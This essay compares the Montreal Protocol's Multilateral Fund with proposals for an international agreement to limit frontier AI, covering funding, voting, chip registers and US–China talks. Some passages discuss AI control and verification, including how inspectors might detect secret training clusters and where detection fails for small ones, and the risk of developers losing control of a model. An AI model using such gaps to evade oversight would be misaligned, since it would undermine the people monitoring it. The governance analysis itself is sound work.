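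Inside Climate News contrasts India's decision to join the ozone treaty with its 2015 announcement that it would double coal production. Barrett told the outlet that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders".

*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, by Barrett and Kaufman, proposes climate agreements for individual industries, with access to trade as the reward for joining and different terms for rich and poor countries. A general climate-related trade ban would be much harder to run than the ozone one. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions depending on how each factory got its electricity.

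The donors' gain therefore explains their promise in 1990 better than their three decades of payments. In 1990 China and India could have harmed donors immediately if they had refused to fund the treaty. After that, the harm from underpaying came slowly and was spread across all donors, so factors such as the small bill and the fixed shares probably did more to keep the money coming.

### The North Korean suspension

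In November 2025 the parties to the ozone treaty suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other members, the first time a country had lost trading rights for breaking the treaty's limits. North Korea had repeatedly produced and used more HCFCs than it had committed to, and the parties had warned it at three earlier meetings. The suspension will last until North Korea complies or the parties decide otherwise. The parties adopted the decision without substantive discussion and with no North Korean delegate in the room. One delegate called it a "clear escalation" towards "hard sanctions".

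Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never needed to impose the treaty's trade restrictions. They have since restricted trade with a member for breaking its limits, but in that case they did not use the ban on trade with non-parties.

Money had not secured North Korea's compliance. The country had received more than $10 million from the Fund, according to a table that Tieszen compiled in 2010, and the Executive Committee had approved projects there to end 5,099 tonnes of production and use. But since 2017 the UN Security Council has banned sales of industrial machinery to North Korea, which must have made it hard for the Fund to give its usual help. Sanctions, as well as the country's own choices, may therefore have contributed to its failure to comply.

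The penalty is narrow. North Korea can still make HCFCs for itself, and other countries lose little by ending the trade. The parties were gentler with Mali and Tajikistan at the same meeting. They asked Mali for corrected data or a plan to return to compliance, and asked Tajikistan for a plan while warning of further measures if it failed.

The parties also avoided singling out China over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements implied that emissions in 2023 were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than governments had accounted for, with a warming effect equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's scientific panel estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China. One delegation wanted to ask the panels for more detail on that region, but negotiators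 deleted the request. China said it was working with researchers to find the sources. The evidence was less settled than in North Korea's case, but a dispute with China would also have done the other parties far more harm.

### The proposal to reclassify China

In 2023 the United States proposed treating China as a developed country under the treaty. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) explains that China would have had to meet earlier deadlines and would no longer have qualified for the Fund's money. As a party outside Article 5, it would also have had to contribute to the Fund. Its share would have been large, since it was then paying about 15 per cent of the UN budget, more than any country except the United States.

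The worked example shows why a donor might make such a proposal. As a recipient's exports grow, a trade ban costs it more, and the payment needed to keep it in the treaty falls, perhaps to zero. China had become the world's largest maker of air conditioners, so it had much more to lose from a ban than in 1991. American officials could reasonably have doubted that China still needed to be paid to stay in the treaty.

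The proposal failed before the parties could debate its merits. Adopting the agenda usually takes a few minutes, but at the October 2023 meeting in Nairobi it took about two hours. SilverLining, an American non-profit that attended, reports that many developing countries saw the proposal as a threat to their own status. Delegates eventually agreed on a compromise that left it ambiguous whether the item was on the agenda.

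At the same meeting the parties agreed on a record $965 million budget for 2024–2026, with the United States as the largest contributor. So the American government still promised money to a fund that supported China, even after arguing that China should not qualify. China kept its later deadlines and its access to grants.

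## Which of the Fund's institutions an AI agreement could copy

Negotiators of a frontier AI agreement would have no existing country categories like those that kept China eligible for the Fund's grants. They would have to decide who pays, who receives and who votes, and the published proposals leave much of this undecided.

### What the proposals offer

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

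States that join get access to chips rather than money. Under Article I, only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI presumes approval for chip sales between members and refusal for sales to outsiders. Members still need consent from both the United States and China to buy chipmaking machines. Article XIII gives them no right to use one another's models.

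This offer resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban more than the Fund. A state that joins mostly keeps access to what it could already buy, and accepts inspectors in return. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries pool resources at an earlier stage, so that each could benefit from AI without running a full programme, but they don't say how much money this would take or who would pay.

An earlier draft treaty, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would set a cap a thousand times lower. Its Article VII obliges parties to work together in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, a promise as open-ended as the nuclear treaty's "fullest possible exchange".

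Two other papers compare possible incentives without drafting them as treaty articles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a joint research laboratory, the sharing of AI resources with states behind the frontier, and a ban on trading AI products with states that fail certification. It recommends a treaty requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit to audits by a network of national AI safety institutes. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists options closer to the Fund, including cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund. It also suggests that governments could make access to benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules.

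| Proposal | Passage | What states would receive | Who would pay | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Articles I, III and VI | The right to buy and run AI chips under inspection | The United States and China pay running costs; no benefit fund | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft | Article VII | Unspecified benefits of safe AI | Not specified | Not specified |
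| Scholefield and colleagues | Section 1.4.5 | Joint research, AI resources, trade access | Not specified | A certifying body, for trade |
| Dennis and colleagues | Part III | Computing power, access to models, or money | For money, AI companies or the governments that tax them | Left to future talks |

Newer work has not settled these questions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data. It cites the Global Environment Facility, whose contributors choose their own pledges, as a precedent.

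### A secretariat to check claims

The Fund's separate secretariat would be the easiest of its institutions to copy. The agencies that write funding requests gain from bigger grants, and this conflict of interest would be sharper in an AI fund. Much of the fund's money would probably buy access to models or computing time, and governments would naturally turn to the companies selling them for help writing requests.

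The Environmental Investigation Agency (2025) argues that a treaty's governing body has closer oversight of a fund under its direct authority than of an outside mechanism that merely follows its guidance. An AI fund inside the World Bank would be an outside mechanism. It could start sooner because the Bank already has staff and procedures, but the parties would have less control over what it paid for.

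Scher and colleagues' draft does include a specialist staff, the Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions would track chips, check how operators use them and police restricted research. But the draft includes no staff to review requests for money.

Claims review should be separate from inspection. Under Article X, the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, including inspection results and the location of data centres. A government might accept that as a condition of joining, but it should not have to reveal more secrets to claim a grant. Claims reviewers could work from invoices, contracts and payrolls, and leave data centre visits to the inspectors.

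### A balanced committee

The Fund's Executive Committee divides its seats equally between developed and developing countries, whereas the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft initially has only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They may invite other states to debate but need not give them a vote. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can change the rules faster. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can lower a computing threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval.

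Fourteen countries meeting twice a year could approve grants but not govern limits like that. An agreement might therefore leave the safety limits to the Council and put a benefit fund under a committee with equal seats.

Under this arrangement, recipients would lose the veto over tighter limits that developing countries have under the ozone treaty. An AI council could lower a threshold in a week and leave recipients with costs that their committee had no budget to meet. The agreement could reduce the harm by requiring donors to reopen the budget whenever the council tightened a limit.

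### Who would vote as donors

The Fund's double majority, with its two-thirds threshold, works because the donors number about fifty.

If 100 states joined an AI agreement and only the United States and China counted as donors, either could block any decision alone, because a majority of two is two. The other 98 states would need 34 votes to block one, which would leave 66 in favour, one short of two thirds. Any decision with two-thirds support would already have a majority of recipients, so requiring one would add nothing. The double majority would therefore amount to a two-thirds rule with vetoes for the United States and China.

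Adding other rich countries to the donor group would spread the bill, but the new donors could also outvote the two states that own most of the technology the fund would share. With 31 donors, 16 could approve giving recipients access to an American model over American objections. Under the ozone treaty, a majority could commit American money but not American technology. A workable version might apply the double majority to cash and let each country decide whether to share its own technology. Article XIII of Scher and colleagues' draft already lets a model's owner decide who can access it.

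A wider group would also allow the agreement to copy the Multilateral Fund's 22 per cent cap on a donor's share, which needs at least five donors. If the United States and China paid alone, in proportion to their 2023 shares of the UN budget (22 and 15 per cent), the American share would be about 59 per cent.

China would be a recipient if countries were sorted by income and a donor if they were sorted by AI capability. Dennis and colleagues class countries with a national income of $14,005 a head or less in 2023 as low- or middle-income, and China was below that line. They name China and the United States as the main states with frontier AI companies, and say firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are trying to catch up. The Netherlands and Taiwan are harder to classify by capability. Neither hosts a leading AI developer, but a Dutch company is the only maker of a machine essential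 to advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

There is a fair case for seating both powers among the donors, because both have models that other states want and both would gain if nobody else built a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues already propose that the two powers share the coalition's running costs.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the size of this gap. An agreement that froze the current ranking would leave China second, so its government could argue that it was owed compensation for stopping. Few American legislators would vote for that payment. The most likely compromise is that both countries contribute to a fund for other countries, neither draws on it, and each relies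 on inspection rather than money to hold the other to its promise.

### A claim for a cancelled training run

To illustrate how the Fund's incremental-cost rule, which deducts any savings, might apply to AI, suppose a middle-income state owns 512 of Nvidia's common H100 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the state's chips are worth about $16 million. They estimate that 16 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 512 would need about 23 days.

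The state had planned to train a national model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what DeepSeek's R1 model took. The run would have occupied its chips for three months. The state now agrees to stay below 10²⁴ operations, uses the chips for other work under inspection, and asks a fund to cover three years of costs. The prices in the table are invented.

| Item | $ million | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
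| Access to an existing foreign model | +10.0 | Supplier's bills and usage records |
| Computing time rented while the state's chips move to a monitored site | +2.8 | Rental invoices |
| Moving the chips and installing monitoring equipment | +2.0 | Invoices and a site visit |
| Safety office with 20 staff | +6.0 | Contracts and payroll |
| Less computing time freed by cancelling the run | –2.8 | Market price per chip-hour |
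| Less researchers the project no longer needs | –4.0 | Project payroll |
| **Eligible cost** | **14.0** | |
| Economic growth forgone | 1,500 | Government forecast |
| Military advantage forgone | No figure | Secret plans |

An auditor could check every item in the $14 million. Access to models and rented computing time have market prices, so reviewers could set ceilings for them, much as the Executive Committee did for each kilogram of CFCs. They would also need a rule to exclude AI services that the state would have bought anyway.

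The Fund's formula deducts savings from costs, which would be a weakness in an AI agreement. Cancelling a training run saves money, just as replacing an old chiller did. If the state claimed for nothing else, the formula would produce a negative grant, even though the state had lost the model. The Fund paid refrigerator factories to stop using CFCs, and they could still make refrigerators. An AI fund could only buy the state another developer's model, which the supplier may later withdraw.

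The state's largest claim is for lost growth. It says that its own model would have added 0.1 per cent a year to a $500 billion economy, or $1.5 billion over three years, which is more than a hundred times the eligible cost. Nobody can test this figure, because it depends on how good the unbuilt model would have been and how much better it would have served the country than the foreign one. The government knows the most about this and has an incentive to exaggerate.

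Forgone military advantage is an even worse basis for payment. To prove its loss, a state would have to disclose plans it wanted to keep secret. The loss also depends on what rivals do, since a state gives up much less if they stop too. And a fund that paid for this loss would reward governments for coming close to the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. Security assurances, like those Ukraine obtained, may suit such losses better than money.

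A state could also announce a training run only to be paid for cancelling it. An AI agreement could guard against this with a register of chips and a cut-off date like the one the Fund set in 1995 for new production lines. Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft requires every member to list its larger clusters within 120 days, and the fund could ignore any chips bought later.

If the fund applied the rule to every country, most of its money would go to the countries that were supposed to provide it. The United States and China have the most to give up, because their companies would lose planned models and their researchers would lose jobs. Scher and colleagues mention two precedents for compensating companies and researchers. The American constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists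 to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so an auditor could check payments to them. But frontier states would have to bear these costs themselves, as the ozone donors did.

### Paying for something that did not happen

An AI fund that copied the Fund's practice of paying for verified results would have to verify that nobody in the country had trained a model above the limit.

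Scher and colleagues' draft would supply some of the evidence. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and could rerun a sample of declared work to see whether it matched. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a multilateral body that would certify compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. These could keep sensitive data in the country, and the body would send auditors only when somebody contested the result. The mechanisms are not ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that could resist a capable state.

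Withholding next year's instalment would also be a weaker penalty for AI than it is for ozone. A country that uses too much CFC one year can use less the next, and the damage from a single year is small. A secret cluster the size of the one in the example could reach the limit in 23 days, and whoever had the model could copy it and keep using it after the payments stopped. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably ones of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, which puts the example's 512 chips in the doubtful range.

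The fund could instead pay for steps that an inspector can verify. A state might receive one instalment when it registers its chips, another when inspectors gain access to its data centres, and a yearly sum for a working safety office. These payments would resemble the Fund's support for national ozone offices. Taking these steps would show that a government was cooperating, but it could still be hiding chips or data centres, so the agreement would also need surprise inspections and penalties outside the fund.

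The fund also could not pay for a "safe" model as its verified result. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

### Objections to the ozone comparison

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international AI laboratory and cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for jointly restricting a dangerous technology. The Stimson Center has drawn a similar lesson for cyberspace about combining rewards with penalties.

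*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that addressed fairness. It argues that AI moves faster, involves a wider range of actors and affects competition more immediately. It still recommends joint safety research and payments to countries that safety rules put at a disadvantage.

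The point about scientific agreement is weaker than it looks. *World Ozone Day*, from the German research institute IDOS, notes that even the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss was unsettled in the 1980s, when governments signed the treaty.

The speed of technical change is a more serious objection. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. Over one of the Fund's three-year budgets, the requirement for a model that took 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 4 × 10²², far below the limit. An AI fund could have paid a state for all three years to give up a capability that the state could now have legally. Scher and colleagues would slow this trend by restricting research into better training methods, and their Technical Body could keep lowering the limit. The fund would then need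 yearly budgets, and recipients would find it harder to plan.

Another objection is that sharing access to AI could spread the danger that the agreement was meant to contain, whereas the Fund's grants never supplied factories with more CFCs. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may widen access to harmful capabilities or intensify competition between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led alliance and compares giving users in a member state online access to a model with having the developer transfer a copy to a licensed company there.

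Online access to a model is safer than handing it over because the supplier can refuse dangerous requests. But the supplier can also cut a country off during an unrelated dispute, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing. Refrigerator makers owned the machines the Fund paid for. Recipients of online access would need similar protection, perhaps a contract that only the balanced committee could suspend. Dennis and colleagues also recommend starting with low-risk help such as basic digital infrastructure, which recipients would own but which does less to replace the model they agreed not to build.

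Critics can also object that most recipients would have little to give up in exchange. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that in many agreements on sharing benefits, developing countries offer something in return, such as access to genetic resources. China and India could have built CFC plants, but most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they would give up nothing by promising not to.

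The best reason to pay countries that could not build frontier AI themselves is that they could host developers who can. A developer facing limits at home might move its chips to a country outside the agreement, as CFC users might have moved their factories. Donors would therefore be paying a government to register chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host banned projects. A small country with cheap electricity and room for data centres would then have a stronger claim on the fund than a much larger country without them.

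## Whether an AI agreement would have the conditions that helped the Fund

Negotiators could write a balanced committee or a claims procedure into an AI agreement, but not the four advantages that the Montreal Protocol's negotiators already had or would soon gain. The Fund cost little, companies could make substitutes for the chemicals, the main producers came to support the limits, and the largest developing countries could do donors real harm by staying out.

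### The bill for states without frontier developers

Donors owe the Fund $120 million a year in new money for 2027–2029, according to figures the Ozone Secretariat published after the Kigali meeting. At the price Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100 chip, about $31,000, a year's contributions would buy fewer than 4,000 chips. A single cluster's 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, or 26 years of contributions at the new rate.

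Spending on a single model may go much higher. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) projected that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-4. That would require a data centre with tens of millions of H100-class chips and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The projection assumes that bigger training runs keep producing better models. Even $200 billion would be almost 40 times what donors have pledged to the Fund since 1991, and investors would commit that much only if they expected revenue on a similar scale.

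Paying states that have no frontier developers looks cheap next to such sums. In the worked example of a state that cancelled a training run, the eligible cost was $14 million over three years, including $6 million for a safety office. If 20 states claimed the full amount and 80 claimed only for the office, the fund would need $760 million over three years, close to the $695 million that the ozone parties agreed in Kigali. These costs are invented, but even if the real ones were five times higher, the fund would need about $1.3 billion a year, less than half the price of the chips for one large cluster. A levy of 0.4 per cent on $200 billion of investment would cover the original $760 million.

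Recipients might not accept access to AI systems as an inducement. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing benefits may be redundant if markets spread them anyway, and note that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 were already available in most countries. A government is unlikely to treat something its citizens can already buy as a concession. Many governments also want a say in how AI develops, and dislike relying on foreign systems they cannot influence. They would probably ask for chips, trained staff and data centres of their own.

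On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces that, an agreement could not offer American-built data centres to the countries most interested in hosting them.

Recipients would also compare the offer with what AI companies expect to earn. China and India probably accepted a small first budget from the ozone donors because the treaty also committed donors to covering the two countries' agreed costs later. An AI fund would need a similar promise, which donors could not safely make until someone had worked out the later costs.

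Countries may find inspection harder to accept than funding. Even after almost forty years of cooperation, the parties to the ozone treaties could not agree at Kigali on governance, finance, data sharing and liability terms for countries that might host new atmospheric monitoring stations. Those stations only sample air, whereas an AI inspector would want to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

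### The bill for the United States and China

A limit would cost the two leading AI powers far more. If it left a tenth of a $200 billion investment idle, the loss would be $20 billion, about four times everything donors have pledged to the Fund. Owners could reduce the loss by using some of the chips to run existing models. But they would also lose the profits they expected from untrained models, which no auditor can calculate.

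No third country would cover that cost, and neither power is likely to compensate the other, so both would have to accept it for their own safety. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, but would also expect it to bring large gains in growth.

The ozone donors also bore the cost of their own cuts, but a White House economist had calculated that the benefits would be far larger. The American government views AI differently. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". "SI", short for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.

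A small bill also does not guarantee payment, as Congress showed in 2025 when it cancelled the American contribution to the Fund.

### Candidate substitutes

A refrigerator that uses HFC-134a keeps food as cold as one that uses CFCs. An AI substitute would have to give a country most of the benefits of a frontier model with much less of the danger. That is harder, because the same ability often produces both the benefits and the danger. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

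Narrow systems, which do one task, are the least worrying candidates. An American chip rule issued in November 2026 exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so regulators can evidently separate some narrow uses from general ones. A country that runs a narrow system on its own computers can keep using it whatever the supplier later decides. Others could copy the system, which would matter little for one that reads X-rays but much more for one that designs molecules. But a hospital, a tax office and a software company would each need a different system, and some of those systems have not been built.

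Older or smaller general models would cover more uses. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. On the estimate they cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling so fast that developers working at the limit could match GPT-4 a little under three years after OpenAI trained it. A country that accepted the limit would therefore give up several years of progress but keep a general assistant that many people would find useful.

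The same trend makes this substitute less safe over time. Finke points out that a cap on computing would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. A model under a fixed cap could eventually reach the abilities the cap was meant to prevent, whereas HFC-134a did not become more harmful to ozone as manufacturers got better at making it.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can download and run it. Nobody can then withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's government is courting other countries with open-source AI. Such models weaken an agreement's offer, because they give developing countries a substitute they can keep without joining.

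Hosted access comes closest to providing the benefit of a frontier model, but the supplier can cut the user off. A government could force it to do so in the same way that the November chip rule restricts rented computing. The rule covers chips already installed in foreign data centres if the data centres' owners start renting too much computing to Chinese companies. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

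If a licensed company in the recipient country held a copy of the model, the supplier would find it harder to withdraw, but the model would also be easier to steal. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A newly licensed company in a smaller country would be unlikely to protect the model better than the developers do.

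| Substitute | Benefit compared with a frontier model | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can others copy it? | Can users misuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system run locally | High for one task | No | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Older or smaller model with published weights | Several years behind | No | Yes, without limit | Yes, and they can remove safeguards |
| Copy held by a licensed local company | Nearly all | With difficulty | Yes, if a thief gets in | Less, if the company supervises them |
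| Hosted access | Nearly all | Yes, at any time | With difficulty | Less, because the supplier can refuse |

The two rows that offer nearly all the benefit have a further problem, because somebody must still build the frontier model. Hosted access reduces the danger from users, but not the danger that developers could lose control of the model itself, which is the main concern of Scher and colleagues. If an agreement banned new frontier models, suppliers could offer access only to existing ones, and recipients would again get an older model.

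Substitutes for CFCs arrived quickly after governments set limits, so an AI limit might also push companies to look for safer designs. Finke describes a research agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. A general model with such a proof would be the equivalent of HFC-134a, a CFC substitute. But chemists had already made HFC-134a in the laboratory by 1987, and it still needed testing and factories. Provably safe AI is at a much earlier stage, and nobody can say whether a limit would bring it forward by five years or fail to produce it at all.

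### What the companies support

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in advanced AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge with the Trump administration to strengthen their internal oversight.

The companies added dates on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, lists three commitments. By the end of December, the companies will hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

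These commitments are more specific than the September calls for a slowdown, but they cover less. They concern how companies check their models and don't limit what companies build. DuPont's 1986 offer to accept a cap on the growth of CFC emissions was also modest, but it would have limited what the industry released. Amodei, Altman and Musk have endorsed something closer to a limit, but only in general terms, which leaves open who would slow down first, by how much and under whose supervision.

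Meta's position is mixed. It signed the pledge, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. He asked AI researchers to leave the "default path", which is not a call for a treaty.

The clearest resistance comes from the White House. Trump has dismissed the claim that AI could take over the world and argues that the United States cannot let China take the lead. In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Nvidia, which sells the chips, has an interest in more AI training. Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive in November, favoured selling American chips to China, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

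The prospect of stricter rules at home helped persuade American chemical companies to support a treaty. AI companies have less reason to expect such rules while Trump is president. Pressure for them may grow, since voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they oppose unrestricted data centre construction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But opposition to data centres is often about noise and pollution, which companies could address without accepting limits on their models.

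### Whether a limit could make money

A ban on CFCs forced refrigerator makers to buy substitutes, which the companies that had made CFCs could sell them. A limit on frontier AI would not force customers to replace anything. A bank, for example, could keep using its current model.

The leading developers could still gain from a freeze on training better models, because they would sell their current models for longer and save the cost of the next ones. A freeze would suit American companies better than Chinese ones, because the American models are ahead. The companies just behind the leaders would have the most to lose, because a freeze would keep them behind, and they could slow an agreement by lobbying their governments. Even the leaders may prefer to keep developing better models, because they have raised money on the promise of them.

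Chip makers may come closest to DuPont's position. Belfield proposes that governments first register every advanced chip, then audit who holds them, and later require built-in security features. If a treaty required data centres to replace unmonitored chips with monitored ones, a company such as Nvidia could sell the replacements, much as DuPont sold HFC-134a. Chinese chip makers would also gain if inspectors trusted their products. This market is speculative, because the hardware is years away and Scher and colleagues' draft would let owners keep using older chips under inspection. Auditors and makers of monitoring equipment would profit as well, but they have far less political weight than the developers and chip makers.

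### What an outside state could do

A country outside the agreement could train a powerful model, host companies that wanted to escape limits at home, or publish a model for anyone to download. A tonne of CFCs did the same damage wherever someone released it, and the damage grew slowly with each tonne, but a single published model could reach every country within days.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement, while some states with much less AI capability stay outside it. One of these outsiders then buys enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that the others have time to stay ahead of the outsider.

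His example assumes a high limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the far lower limit of 10²⁴ operations, an outsider would not need to build anything, because the small cluster in the worked example could reach that limit in under a month.

A non-member could also destroy the agreement without training a dangerous model. Finke thinks a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can give states a legal ground to leave a treaty. Under the ozone treaty, a non-member's factories would have offset only part of what members had achieved.

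However, few countries have this kind of leverage. Dennis and colleagues name the United Arab Emirates as a state outside NATO whose companies are pursuing frontier AI. The November chip rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, also outside NATO, as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with restricted buyers. These countries have the most to offer an agreement, while most others could do little to harm it.

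Host states might also keep their leverage longer than the ozone recipients did. Donors that underpaid the Fund in 1993 would not have seen the effect for years, whereas a state hosting large data centres could stop admitting inspectors the month after donors underpaid it. That would give donors a better reason to pay on time, but it would also give the host a way to extract more money.

### Chip supply as a trade restriction

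The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties reduced the payment that recipients needed, and restricting access to advanced chips could do the same for an AI agreement. Belfield proposes that only states with certified AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. CFC production was also less concentrated than chipmaking, with about 15 companies in the early years.

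The American government already restricts chips, though not for that purpose. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to the five countries with a high risk of diversion, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for customers based in the United States.

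The closest parallel to the ozone ban is the rule's warning that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from those countries or add organisations to its Entity List, which requires licences for American exports to those organisations.

A country could escape the ozone ban by joining the treaty or showing that it met the limits, but a Chinese company cannot escape the American rule by training safer models or admitting inspectors. The rule therefore gives it no reason to do either. The threshold is also too high for a strict agreement, because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days without anyone needing a licence.

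The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority. A court may therefore doubt that BIS already had the authority. The rule also cancelled the Biden administration's main plan for controlling chip exports, which the government had never enforced, so a foreign government would have reason to wonder how long the new rule will last.

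Chip exporters also lose sales when the United States enforces the rule, whereas the ozone ban protected companies in the countries that imposed it. American AI companies gain if their foreign competitors have fewer chips, so the industry has mixed incentives.

China's dependence on imported chips may also fade, as its dependence on imported CFCs did in the 1990s. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Trump argued that if America stopped selling chips, China would make its own. Bessent has a reason to play down the Chinese effort, since he supports strict controls, but his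 account and Trump's both point toward China making its own chips.

China can also retaliate on a scale that no country outside the ozone treaty could match. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension would expire later in November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. The United States could probably use chips to press the Emirates or Malaysia into an agreement, but doing the same to China would risk a wider trade war.

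### The American and Chinese talks

No agreement would work without both the United States and China, which set up a forum in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their statements were almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The two countries agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

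The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week and announced on 20 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements.

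Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding. The talks so far concern accidents, testing and human control of weapons. Neither government has announced a limit on training or published anything about paying or supplying other countries. The September statements at least show that both governments see a shared danger, as American and Soviet negotiators had to before they could limit nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which may make it clearer whether the guardrails will go further.

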